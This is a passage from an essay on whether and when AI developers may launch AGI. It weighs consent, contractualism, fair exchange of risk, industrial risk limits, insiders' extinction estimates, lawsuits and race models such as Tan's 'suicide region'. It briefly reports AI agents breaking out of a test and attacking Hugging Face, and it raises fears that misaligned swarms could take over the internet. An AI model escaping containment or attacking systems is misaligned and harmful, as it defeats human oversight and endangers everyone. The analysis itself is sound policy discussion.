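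A different version separates the two issues. Suppose the passengers have a fatal illness, and a hospital across the water can treat it if they arrive before it closes. The jump may now be worth the risk. The driver should still ask the passengers first, since they are sitting right behind her and their lives are at risk.

Häggström concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. The developer has to show before deployment that the risk is small, and critics don't have to show that it is large. He accepts that company leaders have understandable motives, including market pressure and the belief that somebody else will build the technology if they don't, but adds that these motives don't excuse their behaviour.

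OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on his paper, and no catastrophe followed. That is weak evidence about whether the risk was acceptable, because the taxi would also land safely 99 times out of 100.

### Asking everyone

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains the risks and the patient agrees or refuses. Häggström doubts that this model suits a technology that affects everybody. If everyone has a veto, one person in eight billion could stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped most of the inventions that made people richer. But without a veto, people have not consented in the medical sense. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that a procedure without a right to opt out should not be called informed consent.

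Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections where AI risk is a central campaign issue and the voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he suggests that a developer should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

This standard is easier to meet, but it protects people less. If 60 percent of the world agreed to a launch, more than three billion people would face a risk of death they had not accepted. Majorities can reasonably settle taxes and speed limits, but few people think that most residents of a street could vote to test an experimental drug on everyone who lives there. A vote on launching would need some protection for the losing side, such as a cap on the risk, which no majority could raise. Children have the most years to lose and can't vote. Informing voters is also hard when the developer can't defend any particular value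 of *p*.

Customers' consent also does little to justify imposing the risk on everyone else. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service takes on some risk for herself, but she can't accept it for a neighbour who has never used a chatbot.

A launch today would fail any version of this test, because no developer has asked people whether they agree. If the test requires a worldwide vote, a developer might never pass it, even with a very safe system. That is a reason to look for a standard that doesn't depend on everyone's actual agreement.

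### What people could reasonably refuse

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that people should follow rules that nobody could reasonably reject. His theory, contractualism, compares objections one person at a time, so tiny benefits to any number of people can't outweigh one person's death. For a launch, the test is what each person could reasonably accept. This is hypothetical consent, so it doesn't require a vote.

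Scanlon's followers disagree about when to compare the objections. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, distinguishes two camps. The *ex ante* camp considers each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. This permits ordinary driving, since almost everybody gains more from roads than they risk. The *ex post* camp considers the harm people actually suffer. Some pedestrian will die, and her objection to driving is much more serious than a commuter's objection to taking the train.

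The *ex ante* version seems promising for a developer. If Bostrom is right about how long people could live, almost everyone has better prospects with a launch than without one, even at a fairly high risk. But a safer launch later is also possible, and people differ in how much they would gain by waiting. The rule that waiting a year is better when *d* > *m*(1 − *p*) applies to an individual if *m* is that person's own chance of dying that year.

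Suppose *p* is 20 percent and a year of safety work would lower it to 19 percent. A ten-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year, so waiting raises her chance of living to see a successful launch from 80 to about 81 percent. An 85-year-old has perhaps an 8 percent chance of dying, so waiting lowers hers from 80 to about 74.5 percent. The 85-year-old loses more from waiting than the child loses from an immediate launch, so a theory that gives priority to the strongest individual objection seems to favor launching immediately.

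That conclusion is too quick because it assumes the old woman already has a claim to a very long life, even when other people must risk death to provide it. It also gives almost no weight to the seventy or so ordinary years the child could lose. Someone who does not want to live for centuries has an even stronger objection, since he bears the same risk and gains much less.

Looking only at the outcome doesn't settle the matter either, because there are grave objections to both choices. If the launch fails, everybody dies, and if the developer waits, some people die who might have lived. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds problems with both versions of contractualism and proposes one that counts the harms people suffer as well as the risks they have to live under. On this view, a launch would wrong people to some extent even if it succeeded, because they had to live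 with the danger beforehand.

Hypothetical consent could in principle justify a launch. People would find it hard to reject a rule that allowed a launch when the risk was very low, more waiting would barely reduce it, and everyone would share the benefits. But a developer whose system has unsolved foundational problems can't show that the risk is very low. It would also be judging what other people could reasonably accept, even though it stands to profit from the answer and could ask them.

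### A fair exchange of risks

On another account of permissible risk, everyone has a right not to be put in danger, and others may override it only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person in danger. A large total benefit is not enough, because it might all go to somebody else. The account builds on arrangements like driving, where people endanger one another but all use the roads, and insurance pays many of the victims.

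A launch is much less reciprocal than driving. The developer endangers eight billion people, hardly any of whom impose a comparable risk in return. Its staff and shareholders would die in a catastrophe too, but they stand to gain far more than most people if the launch succeeds. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. In the filing, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity.

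Compensation could make the exchange fairer if the disaster were small. But Anthropic said in its IPO filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Compensation would be impossible after human extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

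The developer could pay people beforehand instead. Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life comes to $10 million for someone with 40 years left. At that rate, compensating one person for a 1 percent risk of death would take $100,000, and compensating about 340 million Americans would take $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. People might well ask for more, because economists infer these values from much smaller risks.

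In practice, only a share in what the launch achieves would be enough to compensate people for the risk. A developer could make a binding promise to give everyone access to life-extending treatments and some of the wealth. This would make the exchange fairer, and the company could start on it without waiting for a world vote. But people would receive these benefits only if the launch succeeded, and the promise would not make the launch any safer.

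Endörfer also argues that the *ex ante* view has trouble explaining what we owe to victims. If a risk was in everybody's interest beforehand, it is hard to see why the people it harms should be owed compensation, though most of us think they are. The fair-exchange account explains this better, because it makes helping victims part of what justifies the risk.

### Surgery, and the people who can't wait

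Bostrom compares a launch to risky heart surgery but leaves out the patient's consent. Surgeons sometimes operate without it, for example when a patient is unconscious and would die before waking up. But people can be asked about a launch, and a developer that has time for safety tests has time to ask at least some of them. People also can't opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse surgery.

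A supporter of launching can reply that nobody agreed to wait, either. About 62 million people die each year, and some of them would gladly accept the risk of a launch. It seems odd that a developer should need people's permission to endanger them but not to let them die when it might have saved them.

Ordinary morality limits the danger we may impose on bystanders to help someone else. An ambulance driver may run a red light to save a patient, at a small risk to other motorists, but may not drive through a crowd. The patient's strong claim to help doesn't extend to help that puts bystanders in serious danger. Drug regulators similarly hold back promising medicines until trials are finished, and some patients die in the meantime. Many people accept this even though a drug mostly endangers those who choose to take it.

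Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will reject the distinction between killing and failing to save. They have to use the waiting rule instead, which still often favours some delay when the risk is high and safety work is making progress.

The reply is stronger against a government that bans everyone from launching, because a ban stops people from receiving help that somebody was willing to give, while a company that holds back its own system only fails to help. People who would die during the ban should have a say in it. But that is a reason for the public to decide whether to launch or wait, and it doesn't give a company any special right to decide for them.

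### What other industries accept

Regulators have long had to put numbers on acceptable risk. Aviation rules in the United States and Europe require each possible catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The figure comes from historical accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such system-caused accident per ten million hours and divided this among an assumed 100 possible failures.

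If an aircraft barely met that standard, a ten-hour flight would carry about a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophic system failure. A launch with *p* at 1 percent would be as dangerous as 10,000 such flights, or one every day for 27 years.

For nuclear power, the US regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and international guidance sets a target ten times stricter for new plants. Core damage need not kill anyone, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material, as it mostly did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Five large power reactors, including three at Fukushima, have had core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the benchmark rate. So even an industry with decades of data can underestimate its risks.

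Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers an industrial risk intolerable if it exposes any member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. For workers, who have accepted the job, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The regulator generally considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million acceptable. Between that level and the limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

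British guidance also sets a stricter limit for single accidents that kill many people. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the acceptable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that killed eight billion people would be about once in 800 billion years. This extrapolation gives some idea of how far a 1 percent risk is from normal practice, but it isn't a British safety standard for AGI, since the guidance wasn't written with extinction in mind.

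By contrast, surgeons routinely perform heart bypass operations that carry a 1 or 2 percent risk of death. The patient expects to benefit and has agreed to the operation. A chemical plant that imposed the same risk on its neighbours each year would exceed the British limit by a factor of at least 100.

### Three in a million

Scientists have faced the possibility of ending the world before. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

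The story may not be true. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected it, saying their calculations had shown that ignition was impossible. A technical report on ignition by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, but doesn't give a probability. Some later accounts also changed the figure to one in three million. So Compton's number is better evidence of what a responsible person might say in public about such a risk than of how anyone decided in 1945.

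Häggström points out that the physicists' technical report ends by saying that the complexity of the argument "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". He finds this uncomfortably similar to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably could not replicate itself and gather resources, but called for further research. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists. Their report is dated 1946, a year after the Trinity test, and they had a well-tested theory that could rule the disaster out, which AI developers do not have.

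### What the insiders expect

Leaders and researchers at AI companies give much higher numbers. Amodei has said there is a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (The Business Times, September 2026). The same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he and others there did worry that AI could kill everyone. He himself put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Altman called it unacceptable to take something like a 10 percent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade, but didn't say what chance would be acceptable.

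| Setting | Level of risk | Event and period |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | 1 in 1 billion | One type of catastrophic failure, per flight hour |
| British public, generally acceptable | 1 in 1 million | Death of an individual, per year |
| Trinity test, attributed to Compton | 3 in 1 million | Destruction of the Earth, one test |
| British public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | Death of an individual, per year |
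| US nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 | Core damage, per reactor per year |
| Hubinger's estimate | More than 10% | AI kills everyone, within ten years |
| Amodei's estimate | 25% | AI goes "really, really badly", no stated period |

The limits at the top are conditions an operator must meet, while the figures from Hubinger and Amodei are personal forecasts. Amodei's bad outcome could include disasters that leave most people alive. Both forecasts also cover AI in general, including other companies' systems, so neither is the *p* of a particular launch.

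Allowing for this narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Suppose Hubinger's risk is exactly 10 percent and comes entirely from 20 equally dangerous launches over the decade. Each launch would then have about a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone, which is still more than 50 times the yearly limit for the British public and around 1,750 times Compton's supposed threshold.

Suppose instead that *p* is 1 percent, which would be low by these insiders' standards. The expected number of deaths is

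0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

A 1 percent risk of killing everyone amounts to 80 million deaths on average, about as many as in the Second World War, or from all causes in 15 or 16 months. This is not a prediction, since there is a 99 percent chance that the launch kills nobody, but it can be compared with the deaths that a delay would fail to prevent. If a year of work would remove the whole risk, waiting would save 80 million lives on average. It would lose at most 62 million, and only if an immediate launch would have prevented every death in the world from the first day.

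Not everybody thinks 1 percent is too high. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept an extinction risk of up to 2 percent in exchange for advanced AI. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter", and argues that AI could save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure of his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he believes is well into double digits.

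He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every launch had a 2 percent chance of ending the world, humanity would be more likely dead than alive after 35 launches. A company that considers only its own next launch can therefore stay within its limit while the industry's combined risk far exceeds it.

### Who could say yes?

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on preparing for systems smarter than their supervisors, and later resigned. His *Principles for the AGI Race* proposes eight principles for people in his former position. Four are about racing, and the others are more about who should make a dangerous decision and on what grounds.

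Saunders wants decision-makers to seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow. For a risk to the whole world, this ideally means involving people in other countries and finding out what the public thinks, not just informing one government. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, but a vague fear that enemies might learn something does not justify it. At a minimum, some of the people deciding should have no money or power at stake. He doubts that people who have spent years building a system and making it safe can think critically about what might still go wrong.

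He also opposes imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, though ten times might be. This ratio depends heavily on the alternative to launching. At a *p* of 1 percent, a launch that saved everyone else would easily pass if the only alternative were never to launch. But suppose a year of work would cut the risk by a tenth. The delay would save 8 million lives on average and lose at most 62 million. The benefits of launching now would then be less than eight times the harms, so by Saunders's tenfold test the developer should wait.

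This test may be too strict because it would sometimes block a launch that is clearly better on average. It requires a margin because the developer's estimates could be badly wrong, but a margin that shrinks as the evidence improves would address that worry more directly.

Saunders also ranks the evidence, from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. Third is a safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing. Further down is the case where developers have patched a system's dangerous behaviour without deeply understanding the cause. He considers this unacceptable where the risk is catastrophic, because nobody knows how many similar problems remain. A developer that has trained away the bad behaviour it found but can't tell what goals its system learned is in roughly this position.

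Saunders's remaining principles are to avoid giving power to people whom nobody can hold accountable, and to notice when one can no longer live up to one's own principles. His time at OpenAI gave him practical reasons for both. When the company was drafting its rules for dangerous models, a senior executive asked whether it might ever want to deploy a system at the "Critical" risk level. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to, and OpenAI adopted one, but the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. When Saunders left, he faced an agreement that threatened departing staff with the loss of valuable shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to undo these agreements after they became public.

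Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Under the statement, the ban would last until most scientists agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures.

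The two conditions cover different objections, since scientists might agree that a system was safe while the public still didn't want it, or the public might support a system that was dangerous. But the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether "public" means one country or the world. Because it applies to the development of superintelligence, it would also forbid some projects long before launch, and it might not cover an AGI that fell short of superintelligence.

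The institute also released a US poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized the results as showing that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The answers don't show this, since a person can dislike the lack of regulation and still want America to develop superintelligence first.

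Polls from 2026 found similar unease, along with some support for continuing. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle option. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 percent thought the pace of development was too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. In an October poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI.

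However, very few people want to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want development to slow down, but most also think the country must develop AI faster than China. They also expect medical and scientific breakthroughs. These answers would be hard to turn into instructions for a developer with a finished AGI. Respondents weren't asked whether they would accept a particular risk of death in return for a much longer life, and Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population.

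The polls do make it hard for a company to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to this risk, and they give it little reason to expect that people would let it decide for them. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI company in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or comfort. They quote the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's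 1 in 4 estimate. To show that they were harmed themselves, they say they had to divert resources from other work (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

State governments have also brought cases. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, as Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported. California sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did.

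Public nuisance law suits this problem in that it covers harm to everybody at once. But courts are more used to handling damage that has happened or is clearly about to happen than a disputed chance of extinction. A court order could stop a launch, but it would bind only the defendants. If the nonprofits lose, that will mean only that the law they relied on doesn't forbid the companies' conduct. The court can't consent to the risk on behalf of the people a launch would endanger.

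An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to impose this risk, at least on its own citizens. It can hold hearings, set a maximum risk and require the developer to share the benefits, and it must answer to voters afterwards. People abroad would face the same danger without having elected that legislature, so their governments would need to agree as well. Häggström wants strict American regulation followed by binding international agreements. A bad government might approve a launch for bad reasons, so political approval can't replace evidence that the system is safe. Getting approval would also be slow, but a developer can begin seeking it long before its AGI is finished, so the delay doesn't justify launching without it.

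## Does a rival's progress justify launching?

A developer that wants public approval may not have time to get it if a rival is a few months behind. Suppose the developer has a finished AGI with a *p* of 10 percent. Launching it would be reckless if there were no rival. But a less careful company will finish its own system within the year and launch it immediately, with a *p* of 30 percent. If the first developer waits, people will face a 30 percent risk instead of a 10 percent risk.

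AI strategists call this the deployment problem. A developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but if it moves too slowly, a more reckless company may cause one instead. People who argue for launching on these grounds can agree that a 10 percent risk is appalling. They claim only that the developer should compare the risk from launching, *p*, with the risk people will face if it holds back, rather than with zero.

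### What the comparison needs

The comparison depends on more than the two risks. Let *r* be the chance that the rival's launch ends in catastrophe and *q* the chance that the rival launches at all if the developer waits. Let *k* be the chance that the developer's own launch, if it goes well, stops the rival's. For someone who cares only about humanity surviving the next year or so, launching is better when

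(1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *k*)*qr*) > 1 − *qr*

The right-hand side is the chance that humanity survives if the developer waits. The left-hand side is the chance that humanity survives the developer's launch and then the rival's, if the rival still goes ahead. When the developer's launch is certain to stop the rival, *k* is 1 and the rule simplifies to *p* < *qr*.

The table keeps *p* at 10 percent and *r* at 30 percent.

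| Chance the rival launches if the developer waits | Chance a successful launch stops the rival | Survival if the developer launches | Survival if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 0% | 63% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 85% |
| 30% | 100% | 90% | 91% |

People who make the argument usually have the first row in mind. In the second row, the developer adds its own 10 percent risk to a danger that would have existed anyway. A developer whose system carries one-third of its rival's risk should still wait if the rival is less than one-third likely to launch, or if the rival is certain to launch and the developer has less than about a one-in-four chance of stopping it.

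It is unclear how a launch would stop a rival. A company with a safe AGI could use it to fix security holes before a rival's system exploited them, to help governments detect dangerous projects, or to offer a product good enough to draw away customers and investors. These measures might slow another company, but probably not a determined government. An AGI could perhaps disable a foreign data centre, but a private company that used it this way would be committing something close to an act of war.

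*k* and *p* also tend to rise together. A system that can stop every other project in the world needs a lot of power and freedom, and a mistake about its goals would be the hardest to undo. Yudkowsky later proposed a minimal AGI that does one protective task, hoping to get a high *k* without a high *p*, but nobody has shown that this is possible.

The comparison also leaves out what else a developer could do with its lead. The developer could give its safety methods to the rival, show a government what its system can do, or offer a merger. Each of these might lower *q* or *r* without a launch.

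### The more careful company may have the worse system

Spending more on safety than a rival doesn't guarantee that a developer's own system is the one to launch, because luck matters too. Test results should count for more than budgets. Suppose alignment is so hard that one firm has a 10 percent chance of producing an aligned AGI, and a less careful rival has a 4 percent chance. The first firm then runs a test on its finished system that passes every aligned system and catches 80 percent of misaligned ones.

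The system has a 72 percent chance of failing the test, in which case the firm knows that it is misaligned. If someone had to launch, the firm should then prefer to leave it to its less careful rival, whose system still has a 4 percent chance of being aligned. If the firm's system passes, the chance that it is aligned rises to about 36 percent, and the firm has a much stronger case for going first.

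A developer that justifies launching by comparing its system with a rival's should be willing to hold its own back if the rival's does better. It could agree with its competitors beforehand that only the system with the best test results will launch, whoever built it. If a developer would launch its own system regardless of the results, it has some other reason for wanting to be first.

### How a race makes everyone less careful

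So far *p* and *r* have been fixed, but competition can raise both. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus care. The winner's level of care is the chance that its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, every team gets nothing.

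Teams' choices depend on how much they mind losing. At one extreme, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Suppose two teams feel this way, their skills vary at random between 0 and 1, and each knows the other's skill. The leader can then take only as much care as its lead without risking defeat. If it is ahead by 0.3 but takes 0.4 of care, it falls 0.1 behind a rival that takes none, so the rival can win by taking slightly less than 0.1. Two random skills differ by a third on average, so the winner's system is safe a third of the time and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams, the average gap between the best two shrinks to a sixth, and the chance of disaster rises to 83 percent.

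Surprisingly, disaster is less likely when the teams know less about their skill. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, each chooses a care level of 0.5, because cutting more corners would add more danger than the extra speed is worth. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent. If each team learns only its own skill, the chance goes back up to 67 percent. Each team then takes care equal to half its skill, so a weak team takes very little, and even the strongest possible team takes only 0.5, the same as when it knew nothing. The effect is clearer when skill matters more. If skill can vary four times as much as care, two teams that know neither's skill take full care and run no risk, while two teams that know both have a 23 percent chance of disaster.

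The danger also depends heavily on how hostile the teams are to each other. In the first example, it would fall from 67 to 42 percent if each team thought a rival's safe AI was half as good as its own.

The result about knowledge may not count against letting companies see how far ahead their rivals are if those companies can make agreements. The teams in this model choose once and can't make agreements, so they can use the information only to adjust how much risk they take. Companies that can bargain might use it to check that everyone is keeping a promise.

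### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, deals with the end of the race, when two players must each decide whether to launch. The winner takes a prize worth *V*. Launching costs *I*, and with probability π the system is aligned. If it isn't, both players lose *D*, whoever launched it.

Tan works out two thresholds for the size of the prize. Above the preemption threshold, launching first is better than coming second. Above the survival threshold, launching is better than getting nothing and losing nothing. If the loser gets no share of the prize, they are

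preemption threshold = *I* / π

survival threshold = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose the chance of alignment is 80 percent, the loss from a launch is 4 and each side's loss from a catastrophe is 100. The preemption threshold is then 5 and the survival threshold is 30. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region.

A prize of 20 falls inside that range. Launching gives an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 4 = −8. Coming second gives −20, because the rival's launch is just as dangerous and the player who comes second gets no prize. If neither launched, both would get zero. Each player would rather lose 8 than 20, so each tries to launch first, and both end up worse off than if they had waited.

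Making the catastrophe worse doesn't weaken the incentive to preempt. Tripling *D* to 300 raises the survival threshold from 30 to 80 but leaves the preemption threshold at 5, because the player who comes second suffers the catastrophe too and the term cancels out. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident that most people survive, won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

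This cancellation depends on the rival being certain to launch. If the rival might hold back, waiting loses 20 only some of the time. With the original numbers, waiting is better whenever the rival is less than 40 percent likely to launch. That threshold rises to 80 percent when the catastrophe is a loss of 300. So the size of the disaster can deter a player who thinks the other side might also be deterred. Tan discusses a model from the research organisation RAND in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. He answers that it describes players who have not yet started racing, while in his own model the opponent accelerates by default. The disagreement is about how likely the rival is to launch, which can't be settled by a mathematical model because it depends on what a particular company or government will do.

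If inspectors can reliably confirm that the rival won't be able to launch for a long time, the developer no longer has to choose between −8 and −20. It can wait and lose nothing, even in the middle of the suicide region. But Tan warns that such monitoring may backfire near the end, because a developer that sees its rival is about to launch a working system may rush out an unsafe one first.

Tan therefore wants to combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. In the example, a share of about 45 percent would raise the preemption threshold to 55, the level someone would choose if they counted both players' losses. He also suggests making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they launch without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a global catastrophe. He admits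 that nobody could pay this, though a smaller deposit would still help.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer assesses safety honestly, one of them may still launch by mistake. Suppose that launching would be a mistake, and that each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them launches. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65 percent.

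When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, so the step happens too often even if all of them mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

The curse also strengthens the argument about rivals. A developer that has correctly judged a launch to be unsafe still has four competitors, and there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of them has wrongly judged it safe. With a *p* of 10 percent and an *r* of 30 percent, a developer that was sure its launch would stop the others should launch if the chance of a rival launch is above 33 percent. The 34 percent chance is just above that threshold, so by this arithmetic the cautious developer should launch because a rival might be mistaken.

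Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor who could go ahead alone should do what the group would do. The developers could pool their evidence and decide together, or follow a majority vote. In the five-developer example, a majority vote cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from 41 percent to about 0.9 percent. A developer that can't talk to the others can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before it launches. If each developer cut its own chance of error to about 2 percent, the chance that any of them launched by mistake would be back to about 10 percent.

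Conformity protects only against errors that the developers don't share. If all five rely on the same flawed test, a vote among them won't catch the mistake. Conformity also depends on the developers wanting the same outcome and differing only in their judgement, but AI companies stand to make a fortune by being first. The developer that most needs to defer is also the one most confident that the others are too timid. Finally, a rule that is too strict can block a safe launch. If each of the five developers had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the launch unsafe, a rule requiring unanimity would block it 41 percent of the time.

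### An argument that every competitor can use

Each company can believe that its own system carries a 10 percent risk and its rival's carries 30 percent, but they can't all be right. If two companies believe this about each other but are in fact equally careful, both will rush to protect the world from the other, and the rush will make both systems more dangerous.

Tan adds this belief to his model and calls the result the "saviour premium". If the developer in the example above thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has only a 70 percent chance, its preemption threshold drops from 5 to below zero. It should then launch even if the prize is worthless, to keep the rival from going first. The effect is stronger the more a developer fears a catastrophe, so a warning shot could speed up the companies that worry most. Tan thinks Amodei, Altman and Elon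 Musk have each justified their part in the race by claiming to be safer than their rivals.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in a resignation statement carried in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in the danger. He said people at Anthropic understood it well, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves. They may be right about their competitors, but this is also the conclusion that suits them best, and they can see much less of OpenAI's unreleased systems than of their own.

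Beliefs about rivals have been badly wrong before, and a race can continue after the reason for it has disappeared. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left after learning in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one. Almost everybody else stayed.

It also matters which rival a developer means. The commentator Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to cost the West its lead. If so, an American developer that cites China as a reason to launch is mostly racing another American company. Fear of China would then be a reason to keep some lead over Chinese developers, but not to launch a month before an American rival.

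### Amodei's middle way

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't defend launching early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he describes a middle way between the mistake of building AI recklessly fast and the mistake of careful companies not building it, which would deny people its benefits or let authoritarian governments get it instead. He had long hoped that a company could do well by being careful and that others would copy it, which he calls a "race to the top".

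Over the summer Amodei decided this was no longer enough. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposes slowing, but not halting, the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up.

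He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. If slowing down gained even a year or two, he believes, researchers could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly holds that safety work is most productive once there is a real system to study. A shared slowdown could also address a weakness in Bostrom's plan, which is that a pause by one company ends when a competitor catches up.

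The plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, which Anthropic has pledged to allow regardless of what other companies do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the American government to consider waivers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for an agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

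In the earlier formula, Amodei is trying to lower *q*, the chance that a rival launches, so that no careful company has to launch first. The early response suggests that *q* is not fixed. Within 48 hours the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI company had endorsed the essay, and within days OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started work on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. An endorsement is easy for a chief executive to give, but a company determined to launch first would have had reason to keep quiet. The response is also some evidence against Tan's prediction about warning shots, because the Hugging Face attack did change what the companies were willing to say, though it may not have changed their payoffs.

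Governments were less keen. Donald Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Amodei had made Xi's response more likely by asking America both to slow down and to protect its lead through tighter controls on chip exports and stronger measures against the theft of models.

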